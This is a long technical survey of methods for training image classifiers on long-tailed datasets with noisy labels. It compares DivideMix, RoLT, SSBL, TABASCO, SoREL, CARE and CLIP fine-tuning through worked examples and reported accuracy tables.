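Suppose the low-loss curve has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 and covers 70% of the images, and the high-loss curve has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The probability that a label is correct then drops below 0.5 at a loss of about 2.1, so an image keeps its label only if the network gives that label a probability of at least 12%. A cat whose label "cat" gets 40% has a loss of 0.9 and keeps its label. A real lynx whose label "lynx" gets 5% has a loss of 3.0, and its calculated chance of being correctly labelled is about 0.002%. Most of the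 images used to fit the two curves belong to head classes, so the curves reflect the losses of lynx images very little.

The lynx image then stays in training without its label. If the networks predict "cat", a correctly labelled tail image becomes a mislabelled one, and training on it raises the loss on other lynx images. DivideMix partly counteracts this with a term that pushes the average prediction towards equal shares for all classes. Wei, Shi and colleagues credit this term for DivideMix handling class imbalance better in their tests than ELR+, another method for noisy labels.

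### Where DivideMix falls below plain training

Yi and colleagues trained DivideMix on their two long-tailed datasets with real label errors. The table shows accuracy in percent on balanced test sets.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Plain training | DivideMix | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101-NLT | 20 | 57.2 | 69.5 | +12.3 |
| Food101-NLT | 50 | 49.9 | 57.2 | +7.2 |
| Food101-NLT | 100 | 44.7 | 42.8 | −1.9 |
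| Animal10-NLT | 20 | 66.1 | 72.4 | +6.3 |
| Animal10-NLT | 50 | 59.9 | 65.8 | +5.8 |
| Animal10-NLT | 100 | 53.0 | 47.6 | −5.4 |

DivideMix was much more accurate than plain training at an imbalance ratio of 20 but less accurate at 100, on both datasets. Nested Co-teaching, in which two networks choose small-loss images for each other, was less accurate than plain training in all six settings.

Average accuracy may also hide losses on rare classes at lower imbalance ratios. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% uniform flips, Hong and colleagues found that DivideMix raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 47.9%. Accuracy on the 30 largest classes rose from 46.8% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the 30 smallest fell from 16.9% to 9.5%. At 60% noise, DivideMix did slightly better than plain training on the smallest classes, with 9.8% accuracy compared with 6.9%.

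The reversal does not appear in every experiment. In *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022) ran DivideMix on their own long-tailed versions of Food-101N and Animal-10N. At a ratio of 100 it reached 52.6% and 64.7%, well above the accuracies Yi and colleagues measured for plain training. Zhang, Tian and colleagues give no plain-training result for these two datasets, so a better training set-up might have raised both accuracies. The reversal did occur in their experiment on the CIFAR-10 design from the HAR tests, where four classes were both rare and noisy. DivideMix led plain training by 10.6 points at a ratio of 10 but trailed it by 1.8 points at 50 and 1.5 at 100.

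The pattern of label errors probably matters as much as the imbalance ratio. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, DivideMix beat plain training by 9 and 12 points in tests by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, who flipped labels in proportion to class size. Hong and colleagues flipped labels uniformly, and at 40% noise DivideMix scored 32.4% while plain training scored 47.8%. With uniform flips at these settings, about 95% of the labels in the smallest class are wrong, so even a good detector can find few correctly labeled images in that class.

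Adding a rebalancing step to a noise filter gives mixed results. Zhang, Tian and colleagues found that logit adjustment raised DivideMix's accuracy from 52.6% to 59.0% on Food-101N at an imbalance ratio of 100, but lowered it from 69.7% to 56.3% on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50 with 50% noise. Yi and colleagues combined logit adjustment with confident learning, another way of filtering out wrong labels, and the combination was less accurate than plain training on both of their datasets at every ratio.

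### Splitting each class separately

A simple remedy is to fit the two curves to each class separately, so that the loss of an image labelled "lynx" is compared only with the losses of other images labelled "lynx". SSBL, by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, does this and then, much like DivideMix, trains on the suspect images without their labels.

On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, replacing the separate splits with one split for all classes lowered SSBL's final accuracy from 62.5% to 59.9% at a ratio of 10, and from 43.9% to 20.3% at a ratio of 100. With 50% noise at a ratio of 100, the same change lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. The benefit of separate splits therefore depends strongly on the noise level and the ratio.

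SSBL also changes the loss to offset the network's preference for head classes. It measures this preference from predictions instead of label counts. For every pair of classes, it averages the probability that the network gives to class $j$ on trusted images labelled $i$, written $M_{ij}$, and computes

$$R_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{M_{ji}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\begin{cases}R_{ij}^{3} & \text{if } R_{ij}>1\\ R_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

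The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies the term for class $j$ in the loss of images labelled $i$. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 30% on lynx images and "lynx" 10% on cat images, the ratio of the two is 3. The "cat" term then counts 27 times as much as usual for lynx images, so the network has to raise the "lynx" score much further. For cat images, the "lynx" term counts a third as much as usual.

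This loss averaged 48.3% over six CIFAR-100 settings, against 46.6% when the factors came from label frequencies and 44.7% without rebalancing. These tests flipped labels in proportion to class size, so the advantage over label frequencies might be larger under uniform flips, which distort the frequencies much more.

Splitting the losses this way is difficult for a class with five labels, because fitting two curves requires estimating five unknowns (two means, two standard deviations and one share) from five losses. SSBL assumes that the losses form two groups and that the labels in the lower-loss group are correct, so it may drop the labels of one or two images even if all five are right.

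### Distance to a class average

RoLT, a method by Wei, Shi and colleagues, uses distance instead of loss to select images whose labels are probably correct. It averages the feature vectors, taken just before the network's last layer, of all images with the same label, and measures how far each image lies from its class average. For each class, it then fits two Gaussian curves to these distances and puts the images that better fit the curve with the smaller mean into a trusted set. Because mislabeled images distort the first average, RoLT recomputes it from the trusted images alone and splits the class again.

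They tested the distance on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly labeled image lies nearer to its class average than a randomly chosen mislabeled one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Noise rate | Many group | Medium group | Few group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.2 | 93.4 | 82.8 |
| 50% | 92.0 | 87.4 | 73.6 |

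The distance carries useful information even in the few group, but when it is used to compare a correctly labeled image with a wrongly labeled one, it puts the two in the wrong order roughly one time in six at 20% noise and one in four at 50%. The figures for the smallest classes are also rough because they rest on few comparisons. A class with four correct images and one wrong one has only four, so its AUC must be a multiple of 25% unless there are ties.

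RoLT assumes that the correct images of a class lie close together and dominate its average. With four correct images and one wrong one, the wrong image makes up a fifth of the average, but the assumption may still hold. With four correct and 22 wrong, as under uniform flips, the average mostly describes other classes. Like SSBL, RoLT also has difficulty fitting two curves to five values. Wei, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the two-curve model can flag correct images as wrong when a dataset has no errors.

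### Tail classes with mostly wrong labels

TABASCO, by Lu and colleagues, targets classes in which wrong labels outnumber correct ones. It too splits each class separately, but it chooses between two measures.

TABASCO's first measure starts from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the network's prediction and the given label, which by itself hardly separates correctly and wrongly labelled images in a tail class. TABASCO multiplies this divergence by the ratio of the network's highest class probability to its probability for the given label. Suppose the network gives "lynx" 1% on a mislabelled cat and 2% on a real lynx, so the divergences are nearly equal. If its highest probability is 60% on the first image, for "cat", and 20% on the second, the ratios are 60 and 10. A cap based on the class's average prediction keeps the ratios from growing too large. With a cap of 15, they become 15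 and 10, which still separates the two images.

This measure works when the wrong images come from many classes that the network already recognises. When they all come from one class, the network gives correct and wrong images similar predictions. TABASCO's second measure therefore compares each image's features with the average features of the images on which the network is most confident. These confident images may be the wrong ones. If their average nearly matches that of another class with more confident images, TABASCO treats the group farther from the average as correctly labelled. This rule assumes that fewer than half of the images in every class are mislabelled.

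When four of a class's 26 labels are correct, TABASCO needs the network to recognise the 22 wrong images, which mostly come from larger classes. This assumption is more realistic than RoLT's because the network does not have to know the rare class well. If a class has only five labels in total, the curves are as unreliable as before.

The main tests by Lu and colleagues used an imbalance ratio of 10. Hong and colleagues also ran TABASCO at a ratio of 100 with 40% uniform flips:

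| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.8 | 22.0 |
| DivideMix | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| RoLT | 60.2 | 24.1 |
| TABASCO | 62.8 | 36.9 |

Of the three methods, only TABASCO did well on both datasets, although it beat DivideMix by less than a point on CIFAR-100.

### A detector that holds under different class mixes

Yi and colleagues' H2E trains one detector for all classes and is designed to stop it from relying on class size or background. It draws three samples from the same data: one with the original class sizes, one with equal numbers per class, and one that favours the rare classes. Images repeat often in the last two, so H2E distorts them at random, most strongly in the third. It then trains the detector with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a classifier that is as good as possible on all the samples at once.

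H2E keeps suspect images but limits their influence. It blends pairs of images, giving each image a larger share when the detector is more confident in its label. It alternates between improving the detector and improving the network. Finally, it retrains the last layer with a loss that corrects for class size and gives low weight to images whose label is not the detector's top prediction.

On ImageNet-NLT with 10% web errors, H2E reached 61% accuracy on the smallest quarter of classes, compared with 51% for LDAM and 34% for MentorMix, a method for noisy labels that does not correct for imbalance. On the largest quarter, H2E reached 67%, LDAM 68% and MentorMix 71%. With 30% web errors, accuracy on the smallest quarter fell to 36% for H2E, 30% for LDAM and 23% for MentorMix.

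H2E's advantage did not carry over to other tests. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% label noise, it scored 52.8%, against 60.8% for plain training. On CIFAR-100 in the same setting, it scored 0.7 points lower than plain training.

For a class with five images, H2E relies on repeated, distorted copies to make up for the variety the class lacks. Cropping and recolouring a photograph of a lynx in snow will not show the network a lynx in a forest. Yi and colleagues did not test classes this small. Their smallest had about 20 images.

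### Results on mini-WebVision

Mini-WebVision, the first 50 classes of WebVision, has an imbalance ratio of about 7 as collected. Two groups removed images to raise the ratio. The table gives accuracy on WebVision's validation images. SSBL2 averages the predictions of two SSBL networks, because DivideMix and RoLT+ also use two.

| Method | Tested by | Ratio about 7 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
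| DivideMix | Wei, Shi and colleagues | 77.3 | 64.6 | 55.8 |
| RoLT+ | Wei, Shi and colleagues | 77.6 | 66.3 | 60.7 |
| DivideMix with deferred reweighting | Wei, Shi and colleagues | not given | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| RoLT+ with deferred reweighting | Wei, Shi and colleagues | not given | 70.1 | 65.5 |
| DivideMix | Zhang, Tian and colleagues | 77.7 | 61.4 | 54.8 |
| DivideMix with logit adjustment | Zhang, Tian and colleagues | 77.4 | 69.8 | 64.6 |
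| SSBL2 | Zhang, Tian and colleagues | 78.6 | 70.4 | 66.1 |

RoLT+ replaces DivideMix's single split on losses with RoLT's class-by-class distances and keeps the rest of the method, so the comparison isolates the selection rule. The two had almost equal accuracy at the original ratio, but at a ratio of 100, RoLT+ reached 60.7% and DivideMix 55.8%. The gap in top-5 accuracy was wider, at 87.8% against 73.5%, possibly because DivideMix had almost stopped predicting some of the rare classes.

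Changing the selection rule helped about as much as reweighting the classes, and the two gains were additive. Logit adjustment alone brought DivideMix to within 1.5 points of SSBL2. Adding a rebalancing step is therefore a sensible first change for someone who already runs DivideMix on web images. These results are not broken down by class size, so they do not show how much of the gain went to tail classes.

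### Replacing labels with softer ones

A method that corrects labels has to limit the weight it gives the network's predictions, because the network tends to mistake tail images for head classes. For each suspect image, RoLT gives a quarter of the label's weight to the network's prediction, a quarter to the class whose average is nearest to the image, and a quarter to the given label. It spreads the last quarter equally over all classes.

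With four classes, suppose the network predicts class 1, the nearest average is that of class 4 and the given label is class 2. The new label gives 5/16 to each of classes 1, 2 and 4, and 1/16 to class 3. If the network and the nearest average had both chosen class 1, class 1 would get 9/16 and class 2 would keep 5/16. The given label always keeps more than a quarter of the weight, so a correctly labelled tail image that the detector wrongly flags still helps train the network on its class.

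Wei, Shi and colleagues compared this with simpler choices on CIFAR-100 with a class imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise. All three rows include deferred reweighting.

| Label for suspect images | Many group | Medium group | Few group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given label | 23.8 | 14.5 | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| Network's prediction | 32.8 | 17.1 | 2.3 | 18.6 |
| RoLT's soft label | 30.9 | 21.3 | 6.2 | 20.6 |

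Replacing labels with the network's predictions raised average accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered it on the few group. The soft labels raised accuracy in every group, but the few group still reached only 6.2%.

Hsieh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoREL*, let the network's confidence decide how much of the given label to keep. SoREL first trains the network without labels, by teaching it to produce similar features for two distorted copies of the same picture. It then trains a classifier on these features. Where the classifier disagrees with the given label, SoREL adds to that label's probability the weight

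$$w = p_{\tilde y}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{h^2}{0.2^2}\right),$$

where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the classifier's probability for the given label and $h$ is the class's share of the images. It then rescales the result to add up to 1. In the paper's example, the classifier gives 40% to another class and 30% to the given label, which is a rare class. The given label rises to 0.6 out of 1.3, or 46%, and becomes the likeliest class.

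For a rare class, SoREL's formula doubles the label's probability before rescaling. If the classifier gives a correctly labelled lynx 80% "cat" and 5% "lynx", the result is about 76% "cat" and 10% "lynx", so SoREL protects it much less than RoLT does. The class share also makes little difference when there are many classes. In the long-tailed CIFAR-100 from earlier, the exponential factor is 0.96 for the largest class and 1 for the smallest. For a class with five images, how well SoREL works therefore depends mostly on whether the first stage produced good features.

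SoREL nonetheless has the highest accuracy here on real label errors. At an imbalance ratio of 100, Hsieh and colleagues report 70.6% on Food-101N, compared with 63.7% for SSBL2 and 58.7% for H2E. On Animal-10N they report 75.5%, compared with 69.4% for SSBL2 and 66.6% for H2E. These figures come from separate papers with different training set-ups, and SoREL trains for 200 epochs in each of its two stages.

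Much of SoREL's gain seems to come from training without labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, this training raised accuracy from 17.9% to 34.4%, and the other parts together added only 1.3 points. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the other parts added 7.8 points. SoREL's accuracy on the few group is not comparable with other papers' figures, because its group results match its averages only if that group has about 63 of the 100 classes.

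### Distillation and unlearning

D-SINK, a method by Hong and colleagues, uses two helper networks to correct labels rather than relying on a single network. Both are trained on the same data, one with DivideMix and the other with a reweighting method for class imbalance. A third network then learns from both by distillation. The DivideMix network guides the label of each image, and the reweighting network determines how many images each class should get in total.

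Suppose the third network and the DivideMix network both give three images a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of being a lynx, with the remaining probability on "cat". The expected number of lynxes is then 0.7. If the imbalance network predicts one lynx among the three, D-SINK multiplies the weight of "lynx" by a common factor, about 1.7, and rescales each image's probabilities to add up to 1. The chances become 16%, 30% and 54%, so only the third image, which already had the highest chance of being a lynx, changes from "cat" to "lynx".

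For a tiny class, D-SINK relies on the second helper to predict roughly the right number of images. It does not use the class's label count directly, which helps when that count is wrong. On CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 100 and 40% uniform flips, adding the helpers' guidance to plain training raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.9%, even though the helpers alone reached only 32.4% and 41.9%. Adding it to TABASCO on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10 raised accuracy on the smallest 30 classes from 41.2% to 44.1%. The guidance makes each training step about 12% slower, and training the helpers takes extra time.

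DULL, a method by Chen, Li and colleagues, tries to undo what a network learns from wrong labels. The last feature layer of an image network has many channels, each responding to certain patterns, and DULL trains the network so that each channel serves a single class. For every image, it lists the plausible classes and switches off the channels of all the others. It then trains the network to give the same prediction with and without those channels, so that the features of implausible classes lose their influence on the result.

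DULL's list of plausible classes for an image grows with the disagreement between the label and the prediction. With 100 classes and a disagreement of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the list contains the 30 most likely classes. If DULL classifies the label as wrong, it leaves the labelled class off the list. This is risky for a class with five images, because if DULL rejects a correct label, the image would teach the network to ignore the features of its true class.

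DULL is designed for tail-to-head errors. Under this kind of noise, tail labels are mostly correct and the small-loss rule does badly. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% tail-to-head noise, Chen, Li and colleagues measured 17.4% accuracy for Co-teaching, a small-loss method with two networks, and 34.6% for plain training. At 10% noise, the gap was only 1.3 points.

### Choosing by class size, noise rate and error type

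For classes with fewer than about 20 labels, checking every image by hand is usually the best choice, because there is too little data to separate clean from noisy labels automatically. In long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the 30 smallest classes have about 320 images in total before any labels change, which one person could check in about 20 minutes. If there are too many such classes to check by hand, soft labels that always keep part of the given label, as RoLT's do, are safer than removal.

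A class-by-class split has enough data in classes with a few hundred labels or more. It is less certain in smaller classes, so it makes sense to inspect what it rejects before trusting it.

Whether to filter a tail class should depend on its noise rate, as measured by an audit. If few of its labels are wrong, filtering gains little and can do a lot of harm. On Animal10-NLT, which probably has a low noise rate, LDAM reached 68.2% accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 100 without looking for wrong labels, compared with 66.6% for H2E and 47.6% for DivideMix. If the head classes are noisy, filtering only those leaves the tail intact.

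RoLT+ or SSBL2 with a rebalancing step is a reasonable choice when a moderate share of the labels in every class is wrong. TABASCO's assumptions fit better when most labels in the tail classes are wrong, because a class's average and its own losses then become unreliable.

The type of label error matters most when deciding what to do with rejected images. DivideMix, RoLT, SSBL, TABASCO and SoREL all give a suspect image a label from the class list, which cannot be right for an open-set error, where the image belongs to none of the listed classes. These methods can still help with web images: on a long-tailed Mini-ImageNet with 40% web errors, Hong and colleagues measured 49.7% accuracy for TABASCO, 47.4% for RoLT and 31.5% for plain training. But if an audit finds mostly open-set errors, dropping suspect images from large classes is simpler and avoids inventing labels for them.

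If the mislabeled images in a tail class nearly all come from one similar class, a person should look at both groups after the split, because the larger and tighter group may be the mislabeled one. If tail images are mostly given head labels, the images worth recovering are in the head classes, and the search can start with those that the network, or a model already trained on captioned web images, assigns to a rare class.

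## Starting from a model already trained on web images and captions

Most of the accuracies reported so far come from networks trained from scratch on the noisy dataset alone. If a class has five images, some of them mislabelled, such a network has only those images to learn the class from. A model already trained on millions of captioned web images has usually processed many pictures of the class. Fine-tuning (continuing to train such a model on a new dataset) therefore depends less on the new labels.

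### How CLIP classifies pictures

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction and is 1 when the directions are identical. The loss is the cross-entropy from earlier, with the captions in the batch as the classes and the image's own caption as the correct one. A second term does the same for each caption, with the images as the classes.

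To classify a picture, one puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a lynx" and compares the sentences with the picture. If $f$ is the picture's vector and $t_k$ the vector of the sentence for class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s\cos(t_k,f)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{s\cos(t_j,f)}},$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. With a scale of 100, similarities of 0.28 for "lynx" and 0.26 for "cat" give probabilities of about 88% and 12% if all other classes are far behind. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled images of the classes.

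The wording of the sentence around the class name can greatly affect accuracy. Parashar and colleagues tested a public version of CLIP on satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. Its accuracy was 28.6% with the bare class names, 36.6% with "a photo of" before each name, and 51.5% with the average of many sentences written by OpenAI. On ImageNet, the gap between the bare names and OpenAI's sentences was only 2.2 points.

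Fine-tuning CLIP can change all of its parameters or only a few. AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules to the image network and leaves the rest fixed. Prompt tuning leaves the image and text networks fixed and trains only a few vectors that replace the words around the class name. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 16 of these vectors. Light methods like these are common for long-tailed data because training all the parameters can make results worse. *LT-Soups* (2025) cites an earlier finding that full fine-tuning with logit adjustment can make the features of a class inconsistent, particularly in tail classes.

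### How much the starting model matters

In the CARE paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with AdaptFormer for 20 epochs on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and compared the result with networks trained from scratch. ECBS, which tries to select a clean and balanced subset of the images, was the best method without CLIP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ratio 10, 50% noise | Ratio 100, 10% noise | Ratio 100, 50% noise |
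|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training from scratch | 26.2 | 31.8 | 14.2 |
| ECBS, trained from scratch | 55.3 | 45.6 | 39.1 |
| CLIP without further training | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| CLIP, plain fine-tuning | 77.2 | 71.0 | 63.8 |
| CLIP, logit adjustment | 79.5 | 80.5 | 75.3 |
| CLIP, logit adjustment and CARE | 80.7 | 80.7 | 76.7 |

At an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise, plain fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than CLIP without fine-tuning, so the labels didn't help without rebalancing. Logit adjustment added 11.5 points, and CARE's label correction added another 1.4. CLIP without fine-tuning was 25 points more accurate than the best method trained from scratch.

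Logit adjustment gave much larger gains here than in training from scratch, where it added 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 at the same ratio and noise rate, probably because CLIP's features already separate tail classes from the others. It helped even with uniform flips, under which it was often harmful in training from scratch. In *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, the other 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, it raised fine-tuned CLIP from 62.0% to 66.8% at a ratio of 100 and 60% uniform noise.

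Some of the advantage comes from the larger network, not the captions, because the CLIP model in the table uses a vision transformer. When CLIP's image network was a ResNet, an older design, logit adjustment reached 53.3% at a ratio of 100 and 50% noise, compared with 75.3% with the transformer.

Fine-tuned CLIP also beat earlier methods on datasets with real label errors. On Food-101N at a ratio of 100, it reached 72.6% with plain fine-tuning and 83.7% with logit adjustment, compared with 63.7% for SSBL2, the best earlier method in the comparison. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, plain fine-tuning reached 84.2%, against 80.0% for the best methods without CLIP. Clothing1M was an exception, where fine-tuned CLIP reached 71.2%, slightly below the 72.7% that Wei, Zhu and colleagues measured for plain training. The smallest class in Clothing1M has 19,743 images, so a lack of examples was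 not the problem.

### The accuracy of CLIP before fine-tuning

The value of fine-tuning on noisy labels depends on how accurate CLIP is without it, and published figures differ widely. On the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, the CARE paper reports 54.0% and *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* reports 77.1% for the same CLIP model. On the 50 WebVision classes, they report 62.0% and 74.5% respectively. A likely cause is that the papers put the class names in different sentences, though neither explains the gap.

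On Mini-ImageNet with 60% mislabeled web images and a class imbalance ratio of 100, fine-tuning CLIP with logit adjustment reached 77.6% accuracy, only half a point above the 77.1% that CLIP reached without fine-tuning.

Food-101N may be a stronger case. The CARE paper reports 69.0% accuracy for CLIP without fine-tuning and 84.1% after fine-tuning with CARE at a ratio of 100. But *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 88.7% for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size on Food-101, which supplies the test images for Food-101N. If both papers used the same test images, CLIP with well-chosen prompts was more accurate than any of the fine-tuned versions.

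Fine-tuning can also greatly reduce accuracy. With 60% asymmetric noise, wrong labels outnumber correct ones in each class, and the network learns to swap the classes. On CIFAR-10 with this noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, plain fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy from 87.2% to 22.4%. Logit adjustment brought it to 63.1%, and the text guidance described below brought it to 74.7%.

### CARE's three sources

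CARE corrects a training image's label using the original label, CLIP's prediction from the class names, and the prediction of the classifier being fine-tuned. The prediction from class names does not depend on the training labels and stays fixed, while the classifier's prediction changes during training.

For each image, CARE keeps a running total for every class. In each epoch, the given label adds 1 to the total of its class. Each of the two predictions adds its probabilities for its $K$ most likely classes, where $K$ is the fourth root of the class size, rounded down. The class with the highest total becomes the image's label. CARE then recounts the class sizes from the corrected labels and uses them for logit adjustment.

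The small $K$ makes CARE more likely to change tail labels. Suppose a cat is labeled "lynx", a class with five images, so $K$ is 1. CLIP gives 70% to "cat" and 25% to "lynx", and the classifier gives 60% and 30%. "Lynx" gains 1 point per epoch and "cat" gains 1.3, so after a few epochs the label changes to "cat". If $K$ were 4, as for a class of 500 images, the two predictions would also add about 0.5 to "lynx", and the wrong label would remain. A real lynx also loses its label if both predictions confidently classify it as a cat.

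Neither prediction alone can override a label, because a probability is never more than 1. Li and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 50% label noise. Using only one prediction left the noise rate at 50.0%, with accuracy at 78.7%. Using both lowered the noise rate to 27.8% and raised accuracy to 80.3%. Accuracy rose 5.0 points on tail classes and fell 1.6 points on head classes.

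Letting $K$ vary with class size made only a modest difference. On Mini-ImageNet with 40% web errors and a ratio of 100, accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 80.7% when $K$ was fixed at 4. Accuracy on tail classes was 74.8%, compared with 73.6%. Across the datasets with real label errors, adding CARE to logit adjustment raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when Li and colleagues tested the WebVision models on ImageNet's validation images.

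### Fewer wrong labels without higher accuracy

An experiment in the CARE paper shows that the overall noise rate can be a poor guide to how well a label correction works. Li and colleagues corrected the labels of CIFAR-100, with a ratio of 10 and 50% noise, using two settings of a method by Chen, Du and colleagues that treats all classes alike. They then fine-tuned CLIP on each set of labels. All figures are percentages.

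| Labels used for fine-tuning | Wrong labels, all classes | Wrong labels, tail classes | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, tail classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| As given | 50 | not given | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Same correction for all classes, first setting | 24 | 70 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Same correction for all classes, second setting | 25 | 59 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| CARE | 28 | 31 | 80.9 | 80.2 |

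Halving the noise rate did not change accuracy at the first setting and lowered it by 2.7 points at the second. CARE left slightly more wrong labels overall but far fewer in the tail classes, and it was the only correction that helped.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrong tail labels, which logit adjustment then amplifies. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because the second setting left fewer wrong tail labels than the first yet did worse on every group of classes, including the head classes. The paper's figures for CARE are also inconsistent, since another table gives a tail-class noise rate of 53% with nearly the same overall rate.

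In the top two rows, making half the labels wrong lowered the accuracy of a lightly fine-tuned CLIP by only about 5 points, from 84.8% to 79.5%. At the same imbalance ratio, the same amount of noise lowered accuracy by 29 points for networks that Wei, Shi and colleagues trained from scratch. Even perfect label correction could therefore add only about 5 points to the fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy.

### Text guidance

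In *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, Li and colleagues use the class-name predictions more directly. They leave the given labels as they are and add a second term to the loss, which pulls the network towards CLIP's prediction for each image:

$$\text{loss}=a\times\text{loss on the given label}+(1-a)\times\text{distance from CLIP's prediction}.$$

The weight $a$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5. With plain cross-entropy, the two terms together train the network on a blend of the label and CLIP's prediction. For example, if $a$ is 0.5 and CLIP assigns 80% to "cat" and 15% to "lynx" for an image labelled "lynx", the network trains towards 57.5% "lynx" and 40% "cat".

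The second term is active only when the labels look unreliable. For each batch, the method computes the share of images whose given label matches CLIP's prediction, and it switches the term off when that share is above a threshold. Images from rare classes can easily have little effect on this decision. In a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the 50 smallest classes have about 9% of the images, so they contribute about 11 images to a batch of 128.

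The guidance helped most where the noise was heaviest. On Mini-ImageNet with a ratio of 10, it raised the accuracy of logit adjustment by 0.9 points with 10% web errors and by 3.5 points with 60%. On CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100 and 50% noise, it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.9%, about as much as CARE did. It made no difference on the WebVision classes.

### Rare concepts in the pretraining data

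CLIP's predictions depend on its training captions, not on the labels or class sizes of the new dataset. Those captions also come from the web, contain many errors, and have long-tailed concept frequencies, as MetaCLIP's query counts showed.

Parashar and colleagues used their counts of class names in LAION's captions, described earlier, to link frequency with accuracy. They filtered the captions with a language model, adjusting the class definitions they gave it until more than 85% of the captions it kept were correct in a small hand-checked sample. The counts still miss anything that appears in a picture but not in its caption.

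Their results compare the least frequent 20% of classes in each test set with the rest, using a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy on ImageNet was 55.2% for the rare classes and 64.8% for the others. Averaged over nine test sets, it was 52.5% and 65.7%, and for 200 bird species it was 40.1% and 69.1%. Food was an exception, with 82.5% for the rare classes and 80.4% for the others. The model recognised night snakes, one of the rarest classes in ImageNet, less than 10% of the time.

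Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appear in five pretraining datasets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program detected it in the picture. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by the same factor, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept would help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

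Common concepts may do better because the pretraining data contain near-copies of their test images. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the link between concept frequency and accuracy remained, as it did for models trained entirely on artificial images and captions. Neither check rules out that rare concepts are harder to recognise, since many are species that closely resemble others.

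The training method of Liang and colleagues is a better test because it changes the frequencies directly. They sorted the training images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures and, in every epoch, drew a new sample from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size raised to the power 0.2. A cluster 1,000 times as large as another then supplies only about four times as many images. Compared with random samples of the same size from LAION-400M, this method raised accuracy from 59.8% to 65.0% on ImageNet and from 31.9% to 42.1% on a test set of rare concepts. Frequency therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, even if rare concepts are also harder to learn.

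Udandarao and colleagues estimated how many captions do not match their pictures, counting a pair as mismatched if no concept found in the picture also appeared in the caption. They found mismatches in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M, about 17% in two smaller sets of captioned web images, and 36.5% in YFCC-15M, which comes from Flickr. LAION's makers had already used CLIP to remove poorly matching pairs, which probably explains its low figure. The measure is lenient, since one shared concept is enough for a match even if the rest of the caption is wrong. It is also an average over all pairs, so the error rate may be higher for captions of rare things.

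### Whether CIFAR and ImageNet flatter these remedies

A class can be rare in a training set without being rare on the web. CIFAR-100 lists its classes alphabetically, so a script that assigns class sizes in that order leaves "wolf", "woman" and "worm" with five images each at an imbalance ratio of 100, even though CLIP's training data must contain very many pictures of women.

CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fits this explanation. Without further training, it correctly classified 66.5% of the training images in head classes and 66.1% of those in tail classes at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 100, the figures were 66.8% and 60.6%, though the 60.6% is based on few images. The gap between head and tail classes is much smaller than the one Parashar and colleagues found between common and rare bird species.

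Liang and colleagues gave rare clusters more weight in pretraining, which should barely help on a test set whose classes were already common in LAION. Compared with a similar low-cost model trained on the same images without rebalancing, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100, 4.6 on ImageNet and 13.8 on the bird species. These gains suggest that the three test sets include classes that were not common in LAION. The extra weight also lowered accuracy on car models by 5.0 points.

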